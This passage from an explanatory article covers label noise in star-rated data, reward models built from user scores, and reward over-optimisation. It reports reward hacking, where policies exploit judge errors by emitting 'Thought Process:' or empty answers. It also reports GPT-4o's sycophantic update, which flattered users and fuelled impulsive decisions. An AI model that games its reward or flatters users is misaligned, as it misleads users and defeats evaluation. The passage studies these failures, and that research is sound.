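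The other condition preserves the ranking and has two parts. Errors must become rarer as texts become clearer, and the gap μ − ν must not grow as texts become more positive. Mixed hotel reviews fit the first part fairly well. The kettle reviews violate it, because the clearer complaint has ten times the error rate of the more ambiguous one.

### Outvoting and memorising

The formula describes a classifier with unlimited data. A real one has a limited number of examples, some of which will be mislabeled by chance. A crude hypothetical classifier can illustrate how much chance matters. It groups training reviews that say the same thing and gives each group its majority label.

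| Training reviews saying the same thing | Chance of a wrong majority, if each label has a 20% chance of being wrong | The same, if the chance is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 68% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 85% |
| 101 | practically zero | 98% |

In the first column of results, extra data solves the problem because wrong labels are a minority, and the larger the sample, the less likely they are to outnumber the correct ones by chance. In the second column, where 60% of the labels are wrong, extra data makes the classifier more likely to be wrong. An error rate this high can occur within one topic even when the overall rate is low. If complaints about late parcels make up 1% of a dataset and 60% of them have good ratings, they add 0.6 percentage points to the overall error rate.

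Wrong labels do somewhat less harm to real models than to the crude classifier. Real models apply what they learn from one text to others, so they may learn from other complaints that phrases such as "nobody apologised" are negative, and then classify some of the reviews about parcels correctly.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, give a general form of the argument. A loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and ρ is the error rate for a given item, meaning μ(x) if the item is truly positive and ν(x) if it is truly negative. On average,

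loss on recorded labels = loss on true labels + average of ρ × (loss on the flipped label − loss on the true label)

The extra term doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so more data of the same kind won't shrink it. When labels are flipped at random and at the same rate in both classes, the term makes an ideal two-class classifier less confident but keeps its predicted probabilities on the correct side of 50%. It can change the classifier's answers if the chance of a flip depends on the text.

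Theory and experiment both support the idea that correct labels can outvote random flips. Natarajan and colleagues proved that suitably adjusted training can approach the best performance on clean labels as data grows, if flips depend only on the class and the two classes' flip rates, μ and ν, add up to less than 1. They also reported over 88% accuracy with 40% of labels corrupted, but they used their adjusted methods on an artificial dataset, so the result doesn't show how well ordinary training would work.

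*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) used ordinary training on images. The researchers added randomly labelled images to a set of correctly labelled ones. On handwritten digits, a network stayed above 90% accuracy with 100 random labels for every clean one. This is possible because the correct digit is still the most common label on average. A hundred random labels give each of the ten digits about ten labels, and the clean label adds one more to the correct digit.

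The network could learn when the correct label was only slightly more common than any wrong one, but it needed a lot of data to do so. With 10 random labels per clean one, it needed about 2,000 clean examples to reach 90% accuracy. With 50, it needed about 10,000.

This result doesn't settle the question for star ratings, for two reasons. Random errors on digits are spread over many wrong answers, but in a two-class sentiment dataset each text has only one possible wrong label, so more than half of the labels have to be right. Rolnick and colleagues also let the errors depend on the digit but never on the particular image, so they didn't test errors that depend on the particular review, such as a low rating given because a parcel arrived late.

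A network can also memorise individual wrong labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced the true labels of a set of images with random ones, and standard networks fitted them easily. The networks did no better than chance on new images, because completely random labels contain no correct majority to learn from. But a network that can memorise random labels can also memorise the wrong labels in an ordinary dataset, so a perfect score on the training reviews is no evidence that their labels are right.

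*Memorization in image classification* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that networks often learn simple patterns before they fit the noise. Stopping training early can therefore keep much of what a network learns from the majority of labels and avoid some of the memorising. In the paper's own experiments, networks that had memorised the same random labels still gave substantially different answers on unseen images. Memorised errors may thus make a model's behaviour on new inputs less predictable as well as less accurate.

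### What happens to language models

Earlier studies of text classification had already distinguished random label errors from realistic ones. BERT, a language model commonly adapted for classification, coped well with randomly injected errors as long as training stopped early, according to a summary in *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023). *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) found that methods for handling wrong labels did not always help BERT and sometimes made it worse. *AlleNoise* (2024) found that established methods of this kind worked very well on artificial errors but failed on a text collection whose errors had arisen naturally.

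More recent work uses fine-tuned language models, which learn from large amounts of general text before training further on a specific task. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) used 10,000 reviews from Yelp polarity, the two-class dataset that Zhang and colleagues built from star ratings. The team flipped some of the training labels, fine-tuned three models and tested them on 1,000 reviews with their original labels.

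| Model | No added flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

With 20% of the labels wrong, the models lost between 0.6 and 3.7 percentage points. At 40%, the losses were large and erratic, even though most labels were still correct. The team repeated the Llama-2 run with three other random seeds, which control the random parts of training, and the scores were 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. A single run at this noise level is therefore weak evidence, and the odd improvement at 30% may also be due to chance.

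The collapsed run scored 27.2%, which is below chance, but it may have often replied with neither label. The models generated their answers as text, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the label. Llama-2 scored 1.1% before fine-tuning, presumably because it rarely replied with either label. The 27.2% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model had learned to reverse the labels.

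The result most relevant to star ratings is in an appendix. GPT-2 reached 82.3% accuracy when 40% of the labels were flipped at random, but only 75.5% when the same number were flipped on reviews chosen for their influence on the model, so the difference came from which reviews were mislabeled. The 75.5% figure also appears in the main results, which suggests that the table above describes deliberately harmful flips and that random ones would have reduced accuracy less.

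Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, found something similar on a different task. They fine-tuned a model of about 395 million parameters to pick the right option for a message, such as which department should handle it. A language model wrote the 2,818 training messages and 1,065 test messages. In one set of runs, they replaced labels with random wrong options. In another run, the replacement was always the wrong option that models trained on clean labels scored highest.

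| Training labels | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86.9% | +6.6 points |
| 10% random | 86.7% | −4.6 |
| 20% random | 83.5% | −12.3 |
| 40% random | 78.1% | −24.3 |
| 20% moved to the most plausible wrong option | 79.4% | −7.2 |

When 20% of the labels were wrong, errors that agreed with one another lowered the score by 7.4 points, more than twice as much as scattered errors did. Each noisy result comes from a single run, and Khan and Misri used the test messages to choose the plausible wrong labels, which may have exaggerated the gap. Rolnick and colleagues had found little difference between errors that favoured easily confused digits and those that favoured other digits. But they usually spread the errors over several classes, and they added mislabelled examples without removing correct ones, whereas Khan and Misri replaced correct labels in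 a small dataset.

The last column of the table matches the compressed log odds in the formula. Wrong labels lowered the model's confidence faster than its accuracy, so the model went from slightly overconfident to badly underconfident. Some of this shift could instead come from the procedure that adjusted the model's confidence, which also used corrupted labels.

Random errors at the rates estimated for two-class star labels (roughly 1% to 7%) would probably do little harm. Khan and Misri couldn't detect any loss at 10%, although their data are compatible with a loss of up to 1.7 points. Errors concentrated in particular kinds of text are more dangerous, but there is less evidence about their effects. None of these experiments trained a modern language model on naturally wrong star ratings and tested it on readers' labels. The closest is Borgholt and colleagues' comparison of models trained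 on readers' labels with models trained on authors' labels, which used a simple regression.

### When the test has the same fault

Researchers usually split one star-rated dataset into training and test sets, so the labels in both contain the same kinds of error. If the test errors are random, this is mostly a nuisance. Let a be a two-class model's true accuracy and e the share of test labels that are wrong. If the label errors have nothing to do with the model's mistakes,

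measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

If 10% of the test labels are wrong, a model that is really 95% accurate scores 86%, and one that is 90% accurate scores 82%. Both scores are too low, and the gap shrinks from 5 points to 4, but the better model still scores higher.

Systematic label errors can make the worse of two models score higher. Suppose a test set has 10,000 reviews, including 1,000 complaints about late parcels. Of those complaints, 600 have four or five stars and so are labeled positive. All the other labels are correct. One model judges every text as readers would, and it matches 94% of the labels. Another has learned from similar data to call complaints about late parcels positive but is right about everything else, and it matches 96%.

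| Model | Score against the stars | Score against readers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the text as readers would | 94% | 100% |
| Calls complaints about late parcels positive | 96% | 90% |

A team that had only the star ratings would choose the worse model, and a bigger test set would make the two-point advantage look more certain. Class-dependent errors cause a milder version of the same problem, because the cut-off that scores best depends on the error rates in the test labels. With the hotel estimates, a model could score higher on the test by moving its cut-off from 0.50 to 0.37.

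The Yelp experiment with flipped labels used the original star ratings as its "clean" test labels, so it measured the effect of the flips the team added but not of the mismatches between stars and text already present in the training and test data.

Khan and Misri had the same problem with labels that no human had written. Before training, they discarded any message whose intended answer differed from the answer on a second, blind pass by a language model. They point out that this doesn't remove mistakes that both passes make. A model from another family then gave answers that differed from 3.5% of the test labels. The fine-tuned model's answers differed from the labels on 39.9% of those disputed messages, compared with 12.2% of the others. Some of its recorded mistakes could therefore be mistakes in the test labels, although the disputed messages may also have been harder.

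Pan and colleagues note that when error rates depend on the text, they generally can't be recovered from noisy labels alone. In the kettle example, 60% of the labels on the complaint about the late parcel were positive because half of the buyers who meant it as a complaint still gave a good rating. The labels would look the same if every rating matched its text and 60% of readers found the review positive.

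## Reward models trained on users' scores for machine-written text

When users score a machine translation or a chatbot's reply, they label the text itself as readers, whereas the stars on a review rate the product. This should make the scores safer to learn from, but users may judge the text poorly or rate something else on the screen. The scores are also meant to record quality, not sentiment, so an accurate translation of a furious complaint should get five stars.

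### From scores to a reward

Let x be the input, such as an English product title, let y be the text the machine wrote from it, and let r be the user's score. The policy, which is the model being trained, gives each possible text a probability p(y | x).

The simplest method uses the score itself as the reward. Training raises

average of (r − r̄) × p(y | x)

where r̄ is the average of earlier scores. If that average is four stars, a five-star translation becomes more likely and a two-star one becomes less likely, with twice the force. Users score only the text they saw, so the policy gets no direct information about other ways of translating the same title.

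A fitted reward model fills that gap. It is a regression R(x, y) that learns to predict users' scores by minimising

average of (r − R(x, y))²

The reward model R can then score any text, including text that no user has seen, and the policy learns to write text that R scores higher. The policy may also learn to exploit R's mistakes.

Developers can instead keep only the texts with five stars and train the policy to imitate them, by raising the average of log p(y | x) over those texts. This is ordinary supervised training, but the policy learns nothing from the translations with lower ratings.

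If scores were unrelated to quality, direct training would reinforce good and bad texts equally often. A model fitted to the scores could do no better than predict the average score for every text, and filtering by score would keep a random sample. Using real eBay ratings came close to producing all three outcomes.

### Stars for translated product titles

In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) collected about 148,000 star ratings from shoppers on eBay's Spanish site, where product titles had been machine-translated from English. When a shopper moved the mouse over a title, the site showed the original, five stars and an instruction to rate the translation. The ratings covered 69,412 titles, and the researchers averaged them where a title had more than one. They described half of the titles as having five stars, but their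 table of dataset sizes lists 40,064 such titles, or 58%.

Three bilingual annotators then scored 1,000 of the titles without relying on the users' ratings. The correlation between their average scores and the users' was −0.05, so the two sets of scores were essentially unrelated.

The annotators are a shaky yardstick, because they barely agreed with one another either (a kappa of 0.12). If one treats that figure as the correlation between two annotators, which is only roughly right, the average of three has a reliability of

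3 × 0.12 / (1 + 2 × 0.12) ≈ 0.29

and even perfect user ratings would correlate with it at only √0.29 ≈ 0.54. The annotators' inconsistency could therefore have halved the correlation, but it can't explain why there was none.

It isn't always obvious whether the users or the annotators were wrong. Users gave one star to the translated title of a listing for bush beans in three colours, and the annotators gave it 4.66. The translation left "Bean Bush" in English and merged two varieties, Purple King and Green Top Crop, into a purple and green "Top Crop King". One star seems too low for this translation and 4.66 too high.

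Another three annotators had the easier task of marking whether they agreed with each of 2,000 user ratings. A majority agreed with 42.3% of them, mostly accepting the high ratings and rejecting the low ones. The team had balanced the sample, presumably to include similar numbers of each score, so low ratings were more common in it than in the full dataset. The annotators would probably have accepted a larger share of the full dataset.

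The ratings that looked doubtful here were the low ones, whereas in product reviews they were mostly high ones attached to complaints. Kreutzer and colleagues suggested that shoppers might have been rating the photograph, the product or their dealings with eBay, and couldn't rule out deliberate sabotage. The shoppers also weren't told what each number of stars meant.

The team trained a neural network on 62,470 of the rated titles to predict the stars from the original and its translation. On titles not used in training, its predictions had a correlation of 0.12 with users' ratings, explaining about 1.5% of the variance. The same kind of network reached 0.88 when trained to predict BLEU, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one. BLEU is an easier target because it always gives the same translation the same score, but the network could evidently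 learn to judge these titles when the scores were consistent.

The team tested whether the stars could improve translations, starting from a model trained on 2.7 million sentence pairs but no product titles. In the table, better translations have a higher BLEU score and a lower edit rate, which measures how much correction a translation needs to match a human one.

| Training | BLEU | Edit rate |
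|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.38 | 57.58 |
| Direct, users' stars | 28.19 | 57.80 |
| Direct, shuffled stars | 28.19 | 57.64 |
| Users' stars plus the fitted reward model | 28.41 | 64.25 |
| Imitating five-star translations | 34.35 | 47.99 |
| Imitating a random selection of the same size | 34.16 | 48.12 |
| Imitating all rated translations | 34.47 | 47.97 |

Training directly on the stars gave the same BLEU whether each translation kept its own rating or was given another translation's. Adding the fitted reward model raised the estimated user reward by 1.49 from 53.93, but BLEU hardly changed and the edit rate got worse. The reward model scored translations with serious faults far too high.

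Imitating five-star translations raised BLEU by six points, but so did imitating a random selection, and the small differences among the last three rows of the table were not statistically significant. The gain came from training on translated product titles, whatever their ratings. Without the random selection for comparison, the team could easily have credited the gain to the star ratings.

The direct methods can learn from consistent scores. When the team replaced the stars with simulated feedback based on BLEU, direct training reached 30.19, compared with 28.20 when they shuffled the feedback, and adding a fitted reward model brought it to 31.11. The comparison with the stars isn't perfectly matched, because the simulated feedback was for the starting model's translations, while shoppers had rated those of eBay's live system.

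Shoppers' searches were a more useful signal. When someone searches in Spanish, eBay translates the query into English, finds products and translates their titles into Spanish. If the shopper clicks on a title, the original query shows the shopper's own words for the product. For example, someone who searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) clicked on a title that translated "lock" as "cerradura". Using 164,065 clicked titles, the team rewarded the model for words that matched the query, so that it would learn to prefer "candado".

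| Training on clicked titles | BLEU | Share of query words in the translated title |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.38 | 46.0% |
| Imitating all of them | 34.39 | 63.2% |
| Imitating them, with a reward for query words | 34.52 | 68.1% |

Nearly all of the gain in BLEU again came from imitation. The reward for query words added only 0.13, although the team reports that difference as significant. The reward clearly improved the use of shoppers' own vocabulary, which was its target and is what a search site needs. The team still had to combine it with imitation, because the model would otherwise have learned to write titles containing only the query. In one example, the model also mistranslated the "foundation" in a make-up brush's title as "fundación", the word for a charitable foundation.

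### Scores for whole conversations

Amazon's Alexa Prize is a competition in which university teams build chatbots for small talk with owners of Alexa devices. The competition connected each user to a random bot and afterwards asked them to rate, from one to five stars, how they felt "about speaking with this socialbot again" (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018, *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*).

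That question is about the user's wishes, so a bored user and a curious one could answer it differently after the same conversation. The user also gives only one score for the whole conversation, which averages 12 turns, so a good joke and three misheard questions get the same score.

One contestant was MILABOT, which Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2017) presented in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*. It produced candidate replies with many methods, from fixed templates to neural networks, and used reinforcement learning to choose among them. According to *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020), its reward model was a linear regression trained on users' ratings:

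predicted score = w₀ + w₁ × feature₁ + … + w₂₃ × feature₂₃

The features included the length of the conversation, how appropriate or generic the bot's reply was, and the sentiment and signs of confusion in the user's words. Because some features describe a single reply, such a regression can score individual replies even though users rated only whole conversations.

In tests with real users, MILABOT performed significantly better than many competing systems. The tests compared complete chatbots, so they don't show how much the learned reward contributed.

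Other attempts to predict Alexa ratings suggest that such a reward would be weak. Venkatesh and colleagues trained a model on about 60,000 conversations, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with users' ratings. *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE* (Walker, Harmon and colleagues, 2021) uses 32,235 conversations with Athena, a later finalist. PARADISE is a framework that uses measurable features of a dialogue, such as its topics and the user's complaints, to predict how well it went. The best model explained 13.5% of the variance in ratings, and its typical error was about 1.26 stars, compared with 1.36 for always guessing the average.

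About 5,000 conversations contained only Athena's greeting, probably because people had started the bot by accident, and all of them got one star. The team left out conversations with fewer than five exchanges, but the remaining ratings were still hard to predict. Only about a fifth of users leave a rating, so estimating the missing ones would have been useful, but the team judged its model too poor for that.

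They suggested training chatbots on conversation length instead, because a model could explain 86% of the variance in length using features available for any chatbot. But being easy to predict doesn't make length a good reward. Its correlation with ratings was only 0.13, and a bot can prolong a conversation by making people repeat themselves. Venkatesh and colleagues checked a random sample and thought this effect was negligible, but their bots weren't optimised for length. A policy rewarded for length might learn to make people repeat themselves.

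### Careless users or different tastes

Ratings may be unpredictable because people give them carelessly, or because people want different things from a chatbot. Removing unpredictable ratings makes sense if the cause is carelessness, but if tastes differ, it discards the opinions of users the developer should be trying to please.

Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, studied 3,608 conversations about films with Gunrock, the bot that won the competition in 2018. (A Likert scale is a numbered rating scale, like the competition's.) Users gave five stars to 44% of the conversations. An expert read 50 of the five-star conversations and gave 27 of them four stars or fewer.

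Two researchers also judged which conversation in each of about 400 pairs would make a user more likely to return. They agreed well (a kappa of 0.83), and the team discarded pairs that were too close to judge. Users' ratings put about a third of the pairs in the opposite order.

| Difference between the two users' ratings | Pairs where the researchers preferred the lower-rated conversation |
|---|---|
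| 1 star | 45% |
| 2 stars | 38% |
| 3 stars | 22% |
| 4 stars | 16% |

Ratings one star apart were little better than chance. Pang and Lee's readers did much better with film reviews and made no mistakes once the ratings were at least a star and a half apart. But both reviews in each pair came from the same critic, who was trying to convey a verdict. Here, the two ratings usually came from different people, whose words to the bot weren't meant to explain their scores.

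Liang and colleagues cleaned the ratings in stages. First they trained a language model to spot conversations in which they had replaced one line with a random one, so that it learned what a smooth conversation looks like. Next they replaced each rating with the average for the 50 most similar conversations and trained the model to predict which of two conversations had the higher average. Averaging 50 ratings cuts purely random error by a factor of about seven.

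Finally they estimated how much each original rating helped or hurt the model's agreement with the researchers. With v(S) as a measure of agreement on 200 researcher-labelled pairs when the model uses the set of ratings S,

value of rating i = average of [v(S with i) − v(S without i)]

where the average covers possible sets of the other ratings, of every size. The team removed ratings with negative values and trained the model again. The table shows how often different models agreed with the researchers on 203 other pairs.

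| Training | Agreement with the researchers |
|---|---|
| Predicting the number of stars by regression | 64.0% |
| Predicting which conversation has more stars | 73.0% |
| The same, with 200 researcher-labelled pairs added | 74.9% |
| Spotting altered conversations, then averaging similar ones | 83.7% |
| The same, then removing harmful ratings | 89.2% |

The model's 83.7% agreement with the researchers' preferences is the most informative figure on taste, because up to that stage the model had learned from conversations and users' ratings but not from those preferences. The agreement suggests that users and researchers share much of their judgement, although individual ratings obscure this.

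The last step is harder to interpret, because it removes ratings according to whether they help the model agree with the researchers. One discarded five-star rating came from a user who asked for Harry Potter films, had to repeat several answers and finally said "stop i gotta go". The user may have given it by mistake, or may have enjoyed the chat anyway. The 89.2% therefore measures how well the cleaned ratings reproduce the researchers' judgement, which may differ from what users want.

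Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, put more trust in the users. One of the two researchers rated 100 conversations from the 2020 competition, 20 for each of the five scores users could give. This expert gave five stars to only three conversations and agreed poorly with the users (a kappa of 0.13, or 0.22 when scores were grouped as low or high). Finch and Choi suggested that an outsider can't reliably infer how a conversation felt to the person in it. That may be true, but with only one expert, it is impossible to tell whether the disagreement came from being an outsider or from that person's strictness.

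Ratings are much more dependable when averaged for each bot. Venkatesh and colleagues found that a bot's average rating correlated at −0.88 with its share of incoherent replies and at 0.93 with recruited judges' scores for how engaging it was. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 stars, but with 10,000 of them the random error in a bot's average is only about 0.015 stars. Amazon could therefore use the ratings to help choose a winner. Training a policy, however, requires information about which replies to change, and a bot's average doesn't contain it.

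### Hearts and thumbs

Reactions to single messages avoid the problem of giving a long conversation only one score. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart that people can attach to a reply from Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. They trained a reward model called P[Love] on a million replies to predict the chance that a reply would get a heart.

Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, and the team labelled all the others 0. If half of all replies please their users, 99.8% of those replies are mislabelled, so μ, the chance of labelling a positive case negative, is 0.998. By the noisy-label formula, even an error rate this high leaves the ranking of replies intact if every pleasing reply has the same chance of a heart. But users often add hearts to end a conversation warmly, and hearts are more common when people seek companionship, recommendations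 or help with personal writing. The reward model is therefore likely to score a warm goodbye above a correct answer about tax, even if both pleased the user.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to remain active in the second week. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of replies with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This correlation may arise simply because people who already liked the chatbot gave more hearts. P[Love] also predicted averages well across ten versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the rate of hearts in live tests.

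The team then trained a 70-billion-parameter model with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts (P[Love]). They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and gave P[Love] a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a weight of 0.1 increased hearts by 9.7% and a weight of 0.3 by 28%. If the starting rate was near 0.1%, the larger increase means about three extra hearts per 10,000 replies.

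This effect is much clearer than the one eBay's stars produced, but it shows only that training on hearts leads to more hearts. The paper's introduction reports the increase "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but in its results both scores fall in the versions trained for hearts, and helpfulness falls more at the higher weight. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. When the team optimized too strongly for P[Love], the model began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

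P[Love] also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, since people rarely add a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering such cases out of the training data helped only slightly, so the team relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias. They advised using P[Love] alongside other checks because on its own it mainly measures positive tone.

OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, made it much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

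A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives user feedback a more limited role. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that the combination might have contributed to sycophancy. It believed the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, OpenAI said the new reward had "likely" amplified the shift. The account doesn't compare the update with a version trained without the thumbs reward, so it doesn't show how much of the change the ratings caused.

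The checks before release shared a weakness with the training because both relied partly on users' approval. OpenAI tries new models on a small number of users and looks at measures that include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that has learned to earn approval would tend to do well on such a test even if its advice had become worse, just as a classifier can score well by copying errors in the star ratings used to test it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when user tests look good.

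## How reward error changes what a model writes

A reward model can score almost every ordinary text correctly and still train a policy badly. Its accuracy is an average over a fixed collection of texts, but the policy's texts change during training. The policy learns to write more of whatever scores highest, so if the reward model scores a certain kind of sentence too highly, the policy will write more sentences of that kind. The share of the policy's texts that the reward model scores wrongly then grows, even though the reward model has not changed.

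### The policy that training aims for

Developers usually restrain the policy with a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, ρ)

Here ρ(y | x) is the probability that the starting model writes text y in response to prompt x, and π(y | x) is the same probability for the policy. KL(π, ρ) is the average of ln(π/ρ) over the texts the policy writes. It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy assigns more probability to texts that the starting model rarely wrote. The weight β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the starting model, so a small β allows strong optimisation.

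The policy that achieves the maximum is

π(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where r(x, y) is the reward and exp is the exponential function. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". One multiplies each text's starting probability by exp(r/β), then divides the results by their sum, Z(x), so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof, which rewrites the training objective as

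β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*)

with π* for the policy in the formula. Training can't change the first term. KL is never negative, so the whole expression is highest when π equals π*.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the starting model as a prior belief about what to write and the reward as evidence that updates it. The updated belief is the ideal policy. A text with zero probability under the starting model still has zero probability under the ideal policy, whatever its reward. Real training only approaches the ideal policy and may stop well short of it.

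Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to reply warmly when people talk about their day. The starting model writes a warm sentence, such as "I'm so glad you told me", with probability 0.30, and the reward model scores it 1. The starting model writes "Great product, highly recommend!" with probability 0.01, and the reward model scores it an inflated 2 because it was trained on reviews. All other replies have a combined probability of 0.69, and each gets a reward of 0. Readers would score the warm sentence 1 and everything else, including the product praise, 0.

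At β = 1, the three weights are 0.30 × e¹ ≈ 0.815, 0.01 × e² ≈ 0.074 and 0.69. They add up to about 1.58, so the product praise's share is 0.074/1.58, or about 5%. At β = 0.25, its weight is 0.01 × e⁸ ≈ 29.8 out of a total of 46.9, so its share is about 64%.

| β | Warm sentence | Product praise | Everything else | Average reward | Readers' average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 69% | 0.32 | 0.30 |
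| 1 | 52% | 5% | 44% | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 16% | 20% | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 35% | 64% | 1% | 1.62 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 99.9% | almost 0% | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The reward model misjudges 1% of what the starting model writes, but 64% of what the policy writes at β = 0.25. Mild optimisation does more good than harm because the overrated sentence is still rare. Under stronger optimisation, the average reward keeps rising while the readers' score falls, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the policy was steadily improving.

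### A weaker push or a wrong direction

Some errors shrink the differences between rewards but keep the texts in the right order. Suppose the reward model correctly gives the product praise a reward of 0 but gives the warm sentence only 0.25. At β = 0.25, the policy writes the warm sentence 54% of the time, compared with 96% if the reward were 1. The developer can restore the 96% by cutting β to 0.0625.

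More generally, replacing the reward r with c × r plus a constant has the same effect as changing the penalty from β to β/c, because the constant cancels when one divides by Z(x). If the reward is the predicted chance of a positive label, constant label error rates μ and ν compress it in this way, with c = 1 − μ − ν. If the reward is the log odds of a positive label, the errors shrink it unevenly, so no single change to β corrects for them, but the ranking of texts by reward stays the same.

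A smaller β makes a systematic error worse. If e(x, y) is the reward model's error on a text, then

π(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) × exp(true reward / β) × exp(e(x, y) / β)

The error acts as a second reward, so overrating a text by two points multiplies its odds by about 7 at β = 1 and by about 3,000 at β = 0.25.

Reward error changes what a policy writes only when the error differs between texts for the same prompt. If the reward model overrates cheerful replies to a customer with a late parcel more than helpful ones, the policy becomes too cheerful. Overrating every reply to that customer by the same amount doesn't change the policy's choice of reply, because the error cancels.

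Random mislabels can also become consistent errors in the reward model. When a checker makes random mistakes each time it scores an answer, they tend to average out over many attempts, but a fitted reward model normally gives the same text the same score. If all five training reviews that contain an unusual phrase happen to be mislabeled, the reward model may overrate that phrase every time the policy uses it.

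### Texts unlike the training data

Optimisation also leads the policy to write texts of kinds that are rare or absent in the reward model's training data. The reward model must then extrapolate, which can add errors even if every training label was right. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of training data in which longer answers are always better, from which the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Accuracy on held-out data wouldn't reveal the mistake, because held-out answers have ordinary lengths too.

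Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of automatic rewards in *Checking the Checkers*. In one experiment they describe, a language model judged answers and scored them too highly when they contained phrases that introduce reasoning. The policy learned to exploit this error, and 94% of its outputs became "Thought Process:". In another, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted. A test set of ordinary answers would probably have contained few empty ones, so it might have missed this error.

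### Over-optimisation with correct labels

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the true score rises and then falls, using models from the GPT-3 generation. Human judgements were too expensive to collect throughout training, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. In each pair of answers, they labelled the one this model scored higher as the preferred answer. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy's answers against a smaller model and checked them against the large model's "gold" score.

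They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. With d for the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constant a describes the early gain and b the later loss, and both depend on the reward model. In the best-of-n formula, the score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. The team chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then held in tests with n up to 60,000.

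Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. The team warned that this might depend on their settings. The invented example behaves similarly, since changing β only changes how far the policy moves along the same path.

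All the training labels in this experiment agreed with the gold model, so the later fall came from what the smaller reward models failed to learn. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledged that the set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Star ratings used as sentiment labels add that kind of mismatch.

The team also showed why simple noise in the reward can't explain the fall. Suppose the reward is the gold score plus independent noise that averages zero, and both are normally distributed. Then

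expected gold score = average + (reward − average) × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the gold score and N is the variance of the noise. If the two variances are equal, each extra point of reward brings half a point of real improvement. More noise makes the improvement smaller but never negative. The team therefore attributed most of the fall to unfamiliar texts, although they didn't test that explanation separately, and noise with more extreme values could also break the formula.

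*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 study found no explicit law for the amount of preference data. A developer therefore can't use that study's curves to work out how many labels would make a given amount of optimisation safe.

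### Flipping a set share of preferences

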